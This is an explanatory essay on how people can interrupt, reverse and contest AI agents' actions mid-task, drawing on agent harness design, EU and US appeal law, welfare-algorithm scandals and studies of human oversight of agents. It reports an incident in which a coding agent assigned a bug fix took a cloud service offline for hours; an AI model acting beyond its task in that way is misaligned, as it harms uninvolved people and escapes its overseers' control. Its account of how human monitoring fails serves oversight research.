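# Interrupting, reversing and contesting the actions of AI agents during a task

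## From a single decision to a task in progress

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions through tools such as a web browser, an email account, a payment service or a computer's command line. A person states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent works out the steps, takes them and reports back at the end. People use agents to write software, file expenses, answer customers and book travel.

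Computers made decisions about people long before AI agents existed. Banks use them to score loan applications, and public agencies use them to calculate benefits. People who object have some established routes, including the right to contest certain fully automated decisions under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Those routes suit a finished decision, where one organisation has produced one outcome that a person can accept or appeal. Someone who objects to an agent's actions may instead find the task half done, with some actions already in effect, one or two under way and the rest not yet begun. A remedy that suits actions at one stage may not help with those at another.

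### How a run proceeds

A language model by itself only writes text. To act, as Joshi explains in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), it needs another program, called the harness. The harness gives the model the task, carries out the actions the model requests, returns the results and repeats this until the task is finished. It also grants permissions, keeps records and can halt the run. Each requested action, such as running a command, sending a message or making a payment, is a tool call. Joshi treats the model's reply as "a request, not a decision". The harness, or a person prompted for approval, can block the action before it is carried out.

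Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* reserves "harness" for the instructions and guardrails under which a model operates, whereas *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) uses it for the whole layer "where delegated authority becomes executable". The wider sense is more useful to anyone who wants to halt an agent, because a stop command has to reach that layer.

An agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the version in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from the user's instruction, descriptions of the available tools, the permission rules and some facts about the machine. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call. If the reply is a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message without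 a tool call. One instruction can set off hundreds of tool calls, and what they produce is often more important than the closing message. A coding agent's main output, for example, is usually the changed code, which is already on the user's machine when the message appears.

According to Joshi, a run can also end when a person presses Stop, when it reaches a limit on steps (about a hundred in Joshi's own harness) or spending, or when it fails outright. Joshi warns that unless the harness reports the cause, a run that finished looks the same as one that failed.

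Whoever deploys an agent chooses how long its loop runs without a person. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) coded 695 publicly reported incidents by how closely a person was involved. They found all twelve of their types of failure at both low and high autonomy, though the failures took different forms. Some high-autonomy incidents harmed people who had never used the agent, and some involved actions that nobody could undo. Press reports cannot show how common such cases are, but these show that the same model can leave a person with very different options depending on how it is set up.

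### A trip moved to the wrong day

The following case is invented. Ruth, a consultant, is due to fly to her firm's other office on Wednesday 14 October to meet a client. The office calendar shows a meeting room booked for her on Wednesday and, in case the meeting slips, on Thursday. At 10:00 one morning the week before, she tells her agent to push the trip back a day. She means Thursday the 15th, but the agent takes her to mean Tuesday the 13th.

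At 10:01 the agent searches for Tuesday flights, and the wrong date appears in the run's log for the first time. At 10:02 it cancels the Wednesday flight, and at 10:03 it buys a Tuesday ticket for €340. At 10:04 it makes two tool calls together. One emails the client to ask to move the meeting to Tuesday, and the other edits the shared calendar, which releases the room on both days Ruth had booked it. A colleague takes the room for Thursday at 10:06. At 10:08 the client reads the email and moves another appointment to free up Tuesday. Ruth looks at her screen at 10:10, when the agent is already comparing hotels.

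Ruth is the delegating user, the person or organisation that gave the agent its task. The client and the colleague are affected persons, people whom the agent's actions affect although they gave it no task. Ruth has the log and a Stop button, while the client has only an email. The colleague has a room that the calendar showed as free, and will lose something only if somebody tries to restore Ruth's booking.

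The same split appears in real incidents. Wang and colleagues describe one in which Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, took a cloud service offline in mainland China for roughly thirteen hours. The people who lost the service had never dealt with the agent.

### Three demands

Interrupting a run means telling the agent to take no further actions. At 10:10, this would save Ruth from a wrong hotel booking but change nothing else. It might not even prevent the booking if part of the work is running somewhere the command does not reach. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that many actors share control over an agentic system, so stopping the activity at one point may leave it running at another.

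To reverse an agent's action is to demand that someone undo it. One way to do this is rollback, which returns a system to a stored copy of its earlier state. Another is compensation, a new action that offsets one nobody can erase, as a refund offsets a charge. But a perfect reversal would be bad for Ruth, because it would restore the Wednesday flight she had asked the agent to cancel. She wants that flight to stay cancelled, the Tuesday arrangements undone and the task finished with the right date. She therefore also needs an override, a human instruction that takes precedence over what the agent would otherwise do.

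To contest an action is to demand that someone judge whether it was right and provide a remedy if it was wrong. The test in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) is whether the affected person can see how to challenge the decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense to them. Stop buttons and undo commands provide none of these.

Existing accounts of contesting tend to start from a decision already made. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), for example, treats contestability as the ability to alter a past decision. That is adequate for a complaint the client might bring next week, but it fits poorly with an objection at 10:05, when the email has been sent and the hotel search has barely begun. Contestability for agents therefore needs to be defined more widely, as the practical ability to challenge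 an action, have someone with authority review it, and obtain a change or a remedy.

One of these demands can easily be met without the others. Ruth can stop the agent without anyone deciding who was at fault, and the client might win an apology months later while all the agent's effects remain. A single term can hide the difference between two of them, as when *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines "interruptibility" to cover both stopping and reversing.

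Public documents on agents describe what agents can do far better than how people can interrupt, reverse or contest their actions. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 research papers and other public documents. The agent's access to tools was clear in 40 of them. A point for intervening before a consequential action was clear in 6, a way to recover from an external effect in 2, and a way to challenge an action in 1. That last document was a general work on contestable design and did not concern a running agent. One person did the main coding, and the counts cover only documented controls, so companies may have others that they do not describe.

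### Four differences from a one-off decision

A bank's system finishes its process when it refuses a loan, but an agent affects the world while its task is still going on. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) describe a job offer that goes out while approval is pending. The approval then fails, but the candidate already has the letter. A chatbot's mistakes are easier to contain. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian note in *Designing for Doubt* (2026) that a user who spots a wrong answer can discard it and nothing outside the conversation has changed, whereas a submitted form or a payment persists. Because an agent's effects come early, the timing of approval requests also matters. Shi and DiFranzo observe that a request comes too late if it appears after the payment or the message.

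Later steps also build on earlier ones. Ruth's agent made one mistake, and the ticket, the email and the calendar edit were each right for a Tuesday trip. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe how an unverified assumption at step two becomes the basis for every later step. The agent typically leaves no record of what it did not know, so an observer sees a sequence of confident actions and no obvious place to step in. The harm can remain even after the earlier step is corrected. In another of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, one branch of a task reserves a meeting room, a second branch sends invitations naming it, and the first branch then cancels the reservation. The guests now have the wrong room, even though the invitations themselves might be easy to withdraw. Objecting to a single action can therefore leave the underlying mistake uncorrected. If Ruth reversed only the calendar edit,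 she would still have a Tuesday ticket and a client expecting her on Tuesday.

Several actions may run at once. Joshi notes that tool calls can finish in a different order from the one in which they started, and Anthropic describes agents that hand parts of a task to subagents working in parallel, so a user can no longer follow the work as a single thread. Parallel actions can also conflict. Trofimov and Novikov imagine an agent with €1,500 to spend on a trip. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel simultaneously. Both bookings succeed, and together they exceed the budget. The agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. A reviewer who examined each booking separately would find nothing wrong with either.

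Finally, an agent's actions can affect systems with different owners. A lender can correct a refusal in its own records, but Ruth's agent affected an airline's systems, her firm's calendar and the client's inbox, and no one party controls all of them. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, explains that payments and sent messages often cannot literally be undone because the agent does not own them.

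Separate ownership can also leave the harness without information about what happened. Suppose a payment service never acknowledges a payment. The harness can try again and perhaps pay twice, carry on and perhaps leave the bill unpaid, or issue a refund for a payment that never went through. Trofimov and Novikov catalogue all of these errors. To see how much the tools help prevent them, they examined the labels on 98,291 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside services. The standard labels give coarse hints, such as that a tool only reads data or may destroy it. They cannot fully express any of the properties that a harness would need to rule out these errors, including whether it can hold an action back or compensate for it afterwards.

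### Commit points

The commit point of an action is the moment after which the agent's system can no longer withdraw it by itself. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, similarly calls an effect irreversible if the software running the agent cannot restore the earlier state alone, as with a sent email. *Cordon* (2026), a design for agent runs with built-in rollback, separates local changes, which the system can undo, from external effects such as messages, which it can hold back but may be unable to recall after release. An action reaches its commit point when it crosses that boundary, which may happen well after the tool call. Each action in Ruth's case has a different commit point.

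| Action | Tool call | Commit point | What fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the Wednesday flight | 10:02 | 10:02 | The airline confirms and puts the seat back on sale |
| Buy the Tuesday ticket | 10:03 | 10:03 the next day | The airline's period of free cancellation ends |
| Email the client | 10:04 | 30 seconds later | The firm's mail system releases the message after a short hold |
| Edit the calendar, releasing the room | 10:04 | 10:06 | The colleague books the room for Thursday |

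A harness could be given the airline's terms and the mail system's hold in advance, but nobody could have predicted at 10:04 that the room would be taken at 10:06. If the colleague had been at lunch, the agent might still have recovered the room at noon. The calendar entry itself can be edited throughout.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets a stricter test for when exact restoration is possible. It requires a full record of the earlier state, the power to write it back without another person's intervention, and no outside party who has seen, received or acted on the change. By that standard, exact restoration would be impossible if an outsider had merely noticed the wrong entry, although the agent could still put the entry and the room back. The paper also distinguishes reversibility from severity, since an action that someone can later put right may do serious harm in the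 meantime. The commit point likewise marks where a remedy starts to depend on other people, not how large the harm is. In this case, the colleague has to give up the room and the client has to rearrange the week a second time.

The intervention window is the time between an error becoming visible and the commit point of the harmful action. In Ruth's run, the error was visible in the log from 10:01, but she was not reading it. By 10:10, the Tuesday ticket was the only one of the four actions her agent could still completely withdraw. The client and the colleague had no access to the log, so the error was never visible to them in time.

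## What appeals against automated decisions have shown

The client who moved an appointment for Ruth can only complain afterwards. Credit applicants and benefit claimants have been in that position for decades, and their experience shows what a right to object can achieve and how easily it can fail.

### The right to contest in EU law

Article 22 of the *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point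 of view and contest the decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody complains. A national law that authorises automated decisions must also give people the right to obtain human intervention, express their views and challenge the decision.

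These rights achieve little if the person who intervenes cannot change the decision. PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, guidance from an EU-funded project, calls for a reviewer who has the authority and capability to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data, including anything the affected person adds. Article 22 itself sets no deadline or procedure for a review. Kaminski and Urban's *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) distinguishes contestation rules, which fix such details in advance, from contestation standards, which leave them open. Article 22 is a standard, so much depends on the deadlines and procedures each organisation sets.

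The word "solely" also narrows the article, which applies only if no human has meaningful involvement in the decision (Privacy Laws & Business, 2025). That left it unclear whether the article applies when one company calculates a score and another acts on it.

In *OQ v Land Hessen*, a lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and delete the entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

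The CJEU ruled that a score is itself a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Under a narrower reading, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the lender could not have explained it because it had not calculated it. The ruling therefore treats the step that settles the outcome as the decision, even if it is not the last step. The woman complained to the data protection authority in October 2018, and the CJEU ruled more than five years later, in December 2023.

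Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would turn the prohibition into a conditional permission. A compromise text from April 2026 keeps the prohibition and adds that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that talks on a final text must wait until the European Parliament has its own position.

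### What an explanation is for

People who don't know why an automated system refused them have little basis for contesting the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this problem in 2025, in a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile operator turned a customer down because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

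The CJEU held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied, mainly so that she could contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. By that standard, an agent's raw log would not adequately explain what the agent did. If a company claims that the explanation contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

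The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how different personal data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. For instance, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if her income had been $5,000 higher.

Huang and Grote argue in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that counterfactual explanations help a person challenge a decision only if the person receives the right ones. Several counterfactuals can be true of the same refusal. A rejected job applicant might have won an interview with one more year of experience, and might also have won it if he had been white. Knowing about the experience helps him with his next application, but only knowing about race gives him grounds to contest this rejection. The employer has an incentive to mention experience and leave out race. Supplying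 every relevant counterfactual is impractical because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of suspect features.

Huang and Grote therefore propose that people should be able to ask the model a limited number of their own what-if questions. They also propose different standards of evidence for triggering a review and for overturning a decision. A serious possibility of error should be enough for a review. The person contesting a decision usually has far less information than the organisation, so requiring proof at the outset would end most challenges before anyone reviewed the case.

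### Reasons without an appeal

US credit law entitles rejected applicants to reasons but gives them no general right to have a human reconsider the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must send a written notice. According to the CFPB, the federal regulator for consumer finance, the notice must either state the specific reasons or tell applicants that they can request them within 60 days. Lenders have 30 days after receiving a complete application to send the notice, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*.

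The regulation, reproduced in BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, does not allow a lender to state only that the applicant "failed to achieve a qualifying score". The lender must disclose the principal reasons for its decision, although the CFPB sets no fixed number of them.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a separate notice telling consumers that negative information about them led to the refusal. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* notes that they then have 60 days to obtain more details, which they can use to dispute an error in a credit report. But if the data are right and the lender's model has misjudged the data, the consumer can do little except apply elsewhere or sue for discrimination.

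In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular on lenders' refusals that rest on complex algorithms. As the law firm Krieg DeVault summarises it, a lender could not excuse itself from giving specific reasons by claiming that its technology was too opaque to understand. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) shows that the agency also withdrew a 2023 circular on the proper use of its sample forms. Lenders must still give specific reasons because the withdrawals did not amend Regulation B, but they did remove the regulator's statement of what that duty means for an opaque model.

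### Three welfare systems

Benefit claimants have usually had more than this, including formal rights of appeal. In three well-documented cases, wrong decisions accumulated for years even though claimants had the right to appeal throughout.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, compared the earnings benefit recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person supplied no payslips or bank statements, the system spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits in the second half. Averaging would show earnings of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those without work, creating a debt the person did not owe.

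Recipients could ask the welfare agency for an internal review and then appeal to a tribunal, but they had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years before. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal, ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, but it kept using the method. Other recipients could not rely on the ruling because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level.

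The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that one recipient's debt had no lawful basis. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021), the court said the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected around A$751 million of it. Appeals had identified the error more than two and a half years before the government acted on it.

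In Michigan, many people missed the chance to appeal. From October 2013 the state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud. When the system found a discrepancy between a claimant's records and an employer's, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud without any human involvement. Penalties reached four times the amount in dispute. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but the agency sent many of the notices to online accounts that people had stopped using when their benefits ended. Some first heard of the finding when the state seized their tax refund.

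The agency later reviewed the findings and reported in 2017 that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings MiDAS had made alone were wrong. Of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part, 44% were wrong. The agency had stopped the fully automated findings in 2015, but claimants had to litigate until 2022 before the state's supreme court ruled that they could sue for damages. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year, nine years after the system went live.

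Officials had a larger role in the Dutch childcare benefits affair. From 2013 the tax authority used a model that scored benefit applications for risk, partly on the basis of nationality, and staff examined the applications with high scores. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that staff could not see from the model why a score was high. The authority also applied an all-or-nothing rule. A parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs, or to document them, could have to repay the whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros.

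Many parents filed objections with the authority and then went to court, where they faced long delays and incomplete files. The larger obstacle was how judges interpreted the law. The country's highest administrative court was independent and had full power to overturn the decisions, but it confirmed them for years because it upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, and it was still settling claims in 2025.

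Institutions resist challenges in recurring ways. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 43 cases in which people made demands of those responsible for an AI system. The institutions denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted people's ability to contest, defended the algorithm, avoided scrutiny, or delayed and made tactical concessions. Successes were often partial or reversible. Pi and colleagues advise people who win a challenge to treat its implementation as a separate stage that needs continued pressure, and Carney's ruling on Robodebt illustrates this need. They chose prominent, well-documented cases, so their study cannot show how often each tactic occurs.

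### What reversal rates leave out

Statistics on appeals are easier to find than audits like Michigan's. KFF, a US health policy organisation, publishes them for Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Medicare Advantage insurers require advance approval for some treatments, and in 2023 they fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those they reconsidered. The figures include decisions by people as well as by software.

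Appealed denials are not a random sample, so the reversal rate of about four in five cannot be taken as the error rate for all denials. Doctors are more likely to appeal when the case is strong, which pushes the reversal rate above that error rate. Other patients with equally strong cases never appeal because they are too ill, do not understand the denial letter or pay for the treatment themselves.

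The arithmetic shows how little the reversal rate settles. Let *a* be the share of denials that people appeal, *r* the share of those appeals that succeed, and *u* the unknown share of unappealed denials that are wrong. If every reversal corrects an error and every failed appeal was rightly refused, the error rate for all denials is

$$E = a \times r + (1-a) \times u$$

With KFF's figures, *E* equals 0.096 + 0.883*u*. The reversal rate is therefore compatible with anywhere from 9.6% of all denials being wrong, if every unappealed denial was right, to 97.9%, if every unappealed denial was wrong. Treating every reversed denial as wrong also overcounts errors, because some appeals succeed only when the doctor sends a document that was missing from the original request.

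Narrowing the range requires examining decisions that nobody appealed. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services did so in a 2022 report, using a random sample of 250 denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Reviewers found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. If that rate also held in 2023, only about 4% of the unappealed denials would have been wrong. The comparison is rough because the years and the standards of review differ, but it shows that a reversal rate above 80% can coexist with a much lower overall error rate. Michigan's review shows the opposite danger, that most of a system's decisions can be wrong while the deadline for appeal passes.

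A low appeal rate isn't reliable evidence of good decisions either. It may mean that people accept the decisions, or that they never received them.

### The critique of human review

Article 22's main safeguard is a human reviewer. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that this reliance on human reviewers is misplaced. He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and compared them with experimental evidence on how people use algorithmic advice. The evidence shows that people often defer to the advice when it is wrong, are often mistaken when they override it, and struggle to judge its accuracy. Green concludes that oversight rules can make matters worse, because they let agencies adopt a flawed system and then blame the official who failed to correct it.

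He would put the burden on the agency instead. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. The Michigan figures support part of his case, since 44% of the fraud findings with some human involvement were still wrong.

Other research gives less reason for pessimism about reviewers. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied call workers who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, with the help of a risk score. The workers did not know that a technical fault had caused the system to display some wrong scores, but they were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. Besides the score, they could draw on the caller's account and other records.

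In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price object to judging human involvement by accuracy alone. A person may also be there to give reasons, treat someone with dignity or take responsibility, and a policy should specify which of these purposes the person serves. This answers Green only in part, because a sympathetic official who cannot spot a false debt does not help the person who has to pay it.

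Green's evidence mainly concerns people who supervise an algorithm as it produces decisions and have little to go on beyond its output and the file it used. In an appeal, the person appealing has a reason to look for the error and often has evidence the system lacked, such as old payslips. That makes an appeal more promising than routine oversight, but only if the reviewer considers the new evidence afresh. A reviewer who only checked that the computer had followed its rules would have confirmed most Robodebt debts.

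### Who bears the wait

Even a successful appeal may come too late to help someone if the decision took effect in the meantime. Under a rule called suspensive effect, an organisation may not carry out a challenged decision until someone has ruled on the challenge. An objection normally suspends the decision in German administrative law, with exceptions such as tax demands, but normally does not in Dutch law.

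In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York City had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. The city had been able to stop payments after seven days' notice and a review of written objections, with a full hearing only afterwards. The court reasoned that a recipient who lost the payments might have nothing to live on and so be unable to contest the decision. It also required the city to give timely notice with reasons, let recipients present their case orally and question adverse witnesses, and provide an impartial decision-maker. The court accepted that some ineligible people would therefore receive money that the city could never recover.

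Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court declined to extend this to disability benefits. It weighed three factors:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure would produce a wrong decision, and how much an additional safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

Disability benefits did not depend on poverty, so the court expected an interruption to harm most recipients less than it would harm people on welfare. It thought written medical evidence made errors less likely than in welfare cases, where an official might have to judge someone's honesty. It also noted that a recipient who won would receive back payments. But the wait for a hearing and a decision was more than a year.

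The parties in *Mathews* also disagreed about the reversal rate, which was 58.6% or 3.3% depending on which decisions one counted. The court considered such figures relevant but not decisive, for much the same reason that one can't tell from KFF's figures how many denials were wrong.

Under the test, the case for suspension is strongest when waiting would cause severe harm that later payment cannot make up for. Private law sometimes provides for suspension too. One of Kaminski and Urban's examples is the US Fair Credit Billing Act, which lets credit card holders withhold a disputed amount while the card issuer investigates.

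### What a working appeal needs

Together, these cases point to six conditions for a working appeal. Most of them depend on there being a single decision made on a specific date.

| Condition | What it requires | Does it assume a single dated decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The person learns of the decision while there is still time to object | Yes: there must be an event to announce, and a known person to tell |
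| Reasons | The person can understand the result well enough to dispute it | Largely: the explanation concerns one result |
| Time | The person has long enough to gather evidence, and the answer comes promptly | Yes: the deadline runs from a date |
| Suspension | The decision has no effect until the review is over | Yes: there must be a gap between deciding and acting |
| An independent reviewer with power | Someone outside the original decision can change it, and can question the rule behind it | No, although one body must have authority over everything that needs to change |
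| A remedy | The organisation reverses the decision or makes up for the harm, and corrects similar cases | Partly: reversal needs a definite outcome to undo, but compensation does not |

Alfrink and colleagues, in *Contestable AI by Design* (2023), define contestability as openness to human intervention throughout an AI system's lifecycle. Their framework includes control over a decision while the system is making it, as well as requests for review afterwards. Huang and Grote prefer a narrower definition because the wider one mixes an individual's complaint with the question of whether anyone should use the system at all. Separating the two helps someone who has been refused a loan and needs to know what to put in a letter of appeal.

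Suspension is less useful to Ruth's client, whose only notice was an email that did not mention any error. It would have had to begin before that email left the firm's mail system, when the client did not know the email existed.

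## When people step in, and where an agent should pause

Ruth, unlike her client, could have caught the mistake before it reached anyone if she had been watching the log. Designers of agents have to allow for users who aren't watching, by deciding which actions should wait for a person's approval and which should go ahead unless somebody objects.

### Interruptions in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often people interrupt Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during a turn, which runs from the user's instruction until the agent stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. People who had used the agent for around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Yet experienced users also let the agent run without any manual approval more often. Newer users did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and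 by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

The two trends are consistent, because users who approve each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and seldom need to interrupt until they switch the prompts off. Anthropic takes the higher interruption rate as a sign that experienced users are still monitoring the agent, but concedes that they may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The rate also doesn't measure how many errors nobody interrupted or how many interruptions came too late.

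Users made many interruptions for reasons other than preventing harm. Anthropic's model, Claude, sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also interrupted because they had all the help they needed (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about what they wanted (5%). Most of these people wanted to steer the task or take it over, so a button that only ends the run would have been a poor tool for them.

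The agent also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Only 11% of its stops were to get approval before acting. The study did not establish whether the agent asked at the right moments.

These figures describe late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, gives no new interruption rates. It does report that the agent took about ten actions on average between two instructions, and sometimes more than 100. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing the default approvals with an automated check, so users may now interrupt at quite different rates.

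### How rare irreversible actions add up

The February study also examined 998,481 tool calls that other companies' software had made through Anthropic's models. Claude judged 0.8% of them irreversible, such as an email to a customer. That sounds negligible, but a long task contains many calls. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance that a task of 100 calls contained at least one would be

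$$1 - 0.992^{100} \approx 0.55$$

or about 55%.

Real calls are not independent. An agent that reads and edits code may make hundreds of calls without an irreversible one, while an agent that answers customers may send an email in every task. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, a task of 100 calls contains 0.8 of them on average. If all the irreversible calls fell in a tenth of the tasks, those tasks would contain about eight each. A harness would then protect people better by checking calls to particular tools than by spacing its checks evenly over the run.

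The 0.8% figure is a rough estimate. Claude rated each call from its immediate context, and could not tell whether a financial trade was real or part of a test. The calls came from one provider's customers, and nearly half of the calls concerned software. Agents that make many calls also count for more in the sample. Rating calls one at a time also misses actions that are irreversible because of other people, as with Ruth's calendar edit.

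### Different people, different moments

Usage statistics average over people who supervise agents in very different ways. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people who each did 20 tasks with a web-browsing agent. Their dataset of 400 tasks, CowCorpus, includes both standard tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, and tasks the participants chose. Participants could take over from the agent at any step and hand control back.

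The researchers grouped the participants by how often they stepped in, how much they then did, how late they did it and whether they returned control:

- Hands-off users almost never stepped in.
- Hands-on users stepped in often, mostly late in the task, and kept swapping control with the agent.
- Collaborative users stepped in earlier and more selectively, and nearly always handed control back.
- Takeover users stepped in rarely and late, then tended to finish the task themselves.

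The reasons people gave for stepping in are more informative than the four groups, which come from only twenty people and a clustering method that produces however many groups the researchers request. People corrected wrong clicks, broke the agent out of loops and dealt with web pages it could not operate. They also discovered their own preferences by watching. Someone who had asked for toothpaste, for example, might not realise they cared about the brand until they saw the agent choose one. A few took control in advance because they feared a mistake they could not undo.

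Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict, at each step, whether the user was about to intervene, so that an agent could ask only at those moments. Training raised the models' accuracy by 61 to 63 percentage points. The better model was right at 85.3% of steps, but a rule that never predicts an intervention would score the same, because users left most steps alone. On a scale where 1 means finding every intervention without a false alarm, the model scored 0.30, compared with 0.26 for predicting an intervention at every step.

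A model trained to predict when users step in learns not to pause where they overlook errors, which is where a pause would be most valuable. In a follow-up by Guo and colleagues, 16 people rated an agent using these predictions 36.8% higher on average than the earlier version. They rated effort, control, speed and fit with preferences, so the ratings could not show whether anyone caught more mistakes.

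### Watching, leaving and missing the error

Many agent runs last a few minutes, which is an awkward length of time. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents daily. Ten often watched the agent to catch errors, and one of them had stopped a run after seeing it look in the wrong folder. But most found the agent's running commentary hard to follow, and watching felt like wasted time. Eleven switched to other work during waits, and seven picked up their phones or opened social media. One reported missing the end of runs "all the time", even while watching for it.

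Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a second chat window that sits beside the agent and lists decisions the agent has made without asking. In a 16-person study, participants switched away less and noticed gaps in their own instructions, but also reported a higher mental workload. For Ruth, a line saying that the agent had read "back a day" as Tuesday the 13th would have been far easier to spot than the same date in a log.

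Better signals can help people catch an agent's errors while busy with something else. In *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 30 people did arithmetic while an agent copied scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers had instructed the agent to put two errors in each column. With an ordinary chat window, an average of 2.51 errors remained at the end of a session. With a small window showing a one-line text summary, the average was 2.32, which was not a significant improvement. With Sidekick, which added a screenshot, a replay of recent actions and a colour that moved from green towards red as the agent ran into trouble, it was 1.31.

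Participants did not spend significantly more time checking the agent with Sidekick, so the gain did not come from more checking. Some of it may have come from Sidekick pausing the agent after a run of failures. Sidekick's colours can also miss problems, because a second model sets them by judging whether each action achieved the user's request or the agent's current subgoal. Ruth's agent succeeded at everything it tried, so her window might well have stayed green.

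People can miss faults in an agent's work even when they look directly at it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks did not detect. The agent had finished and participants could take their time, yet they fixed only 28 of 71 of these faults, or 39%. When they missed a fault, they still rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five in 79% of cases. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than others.

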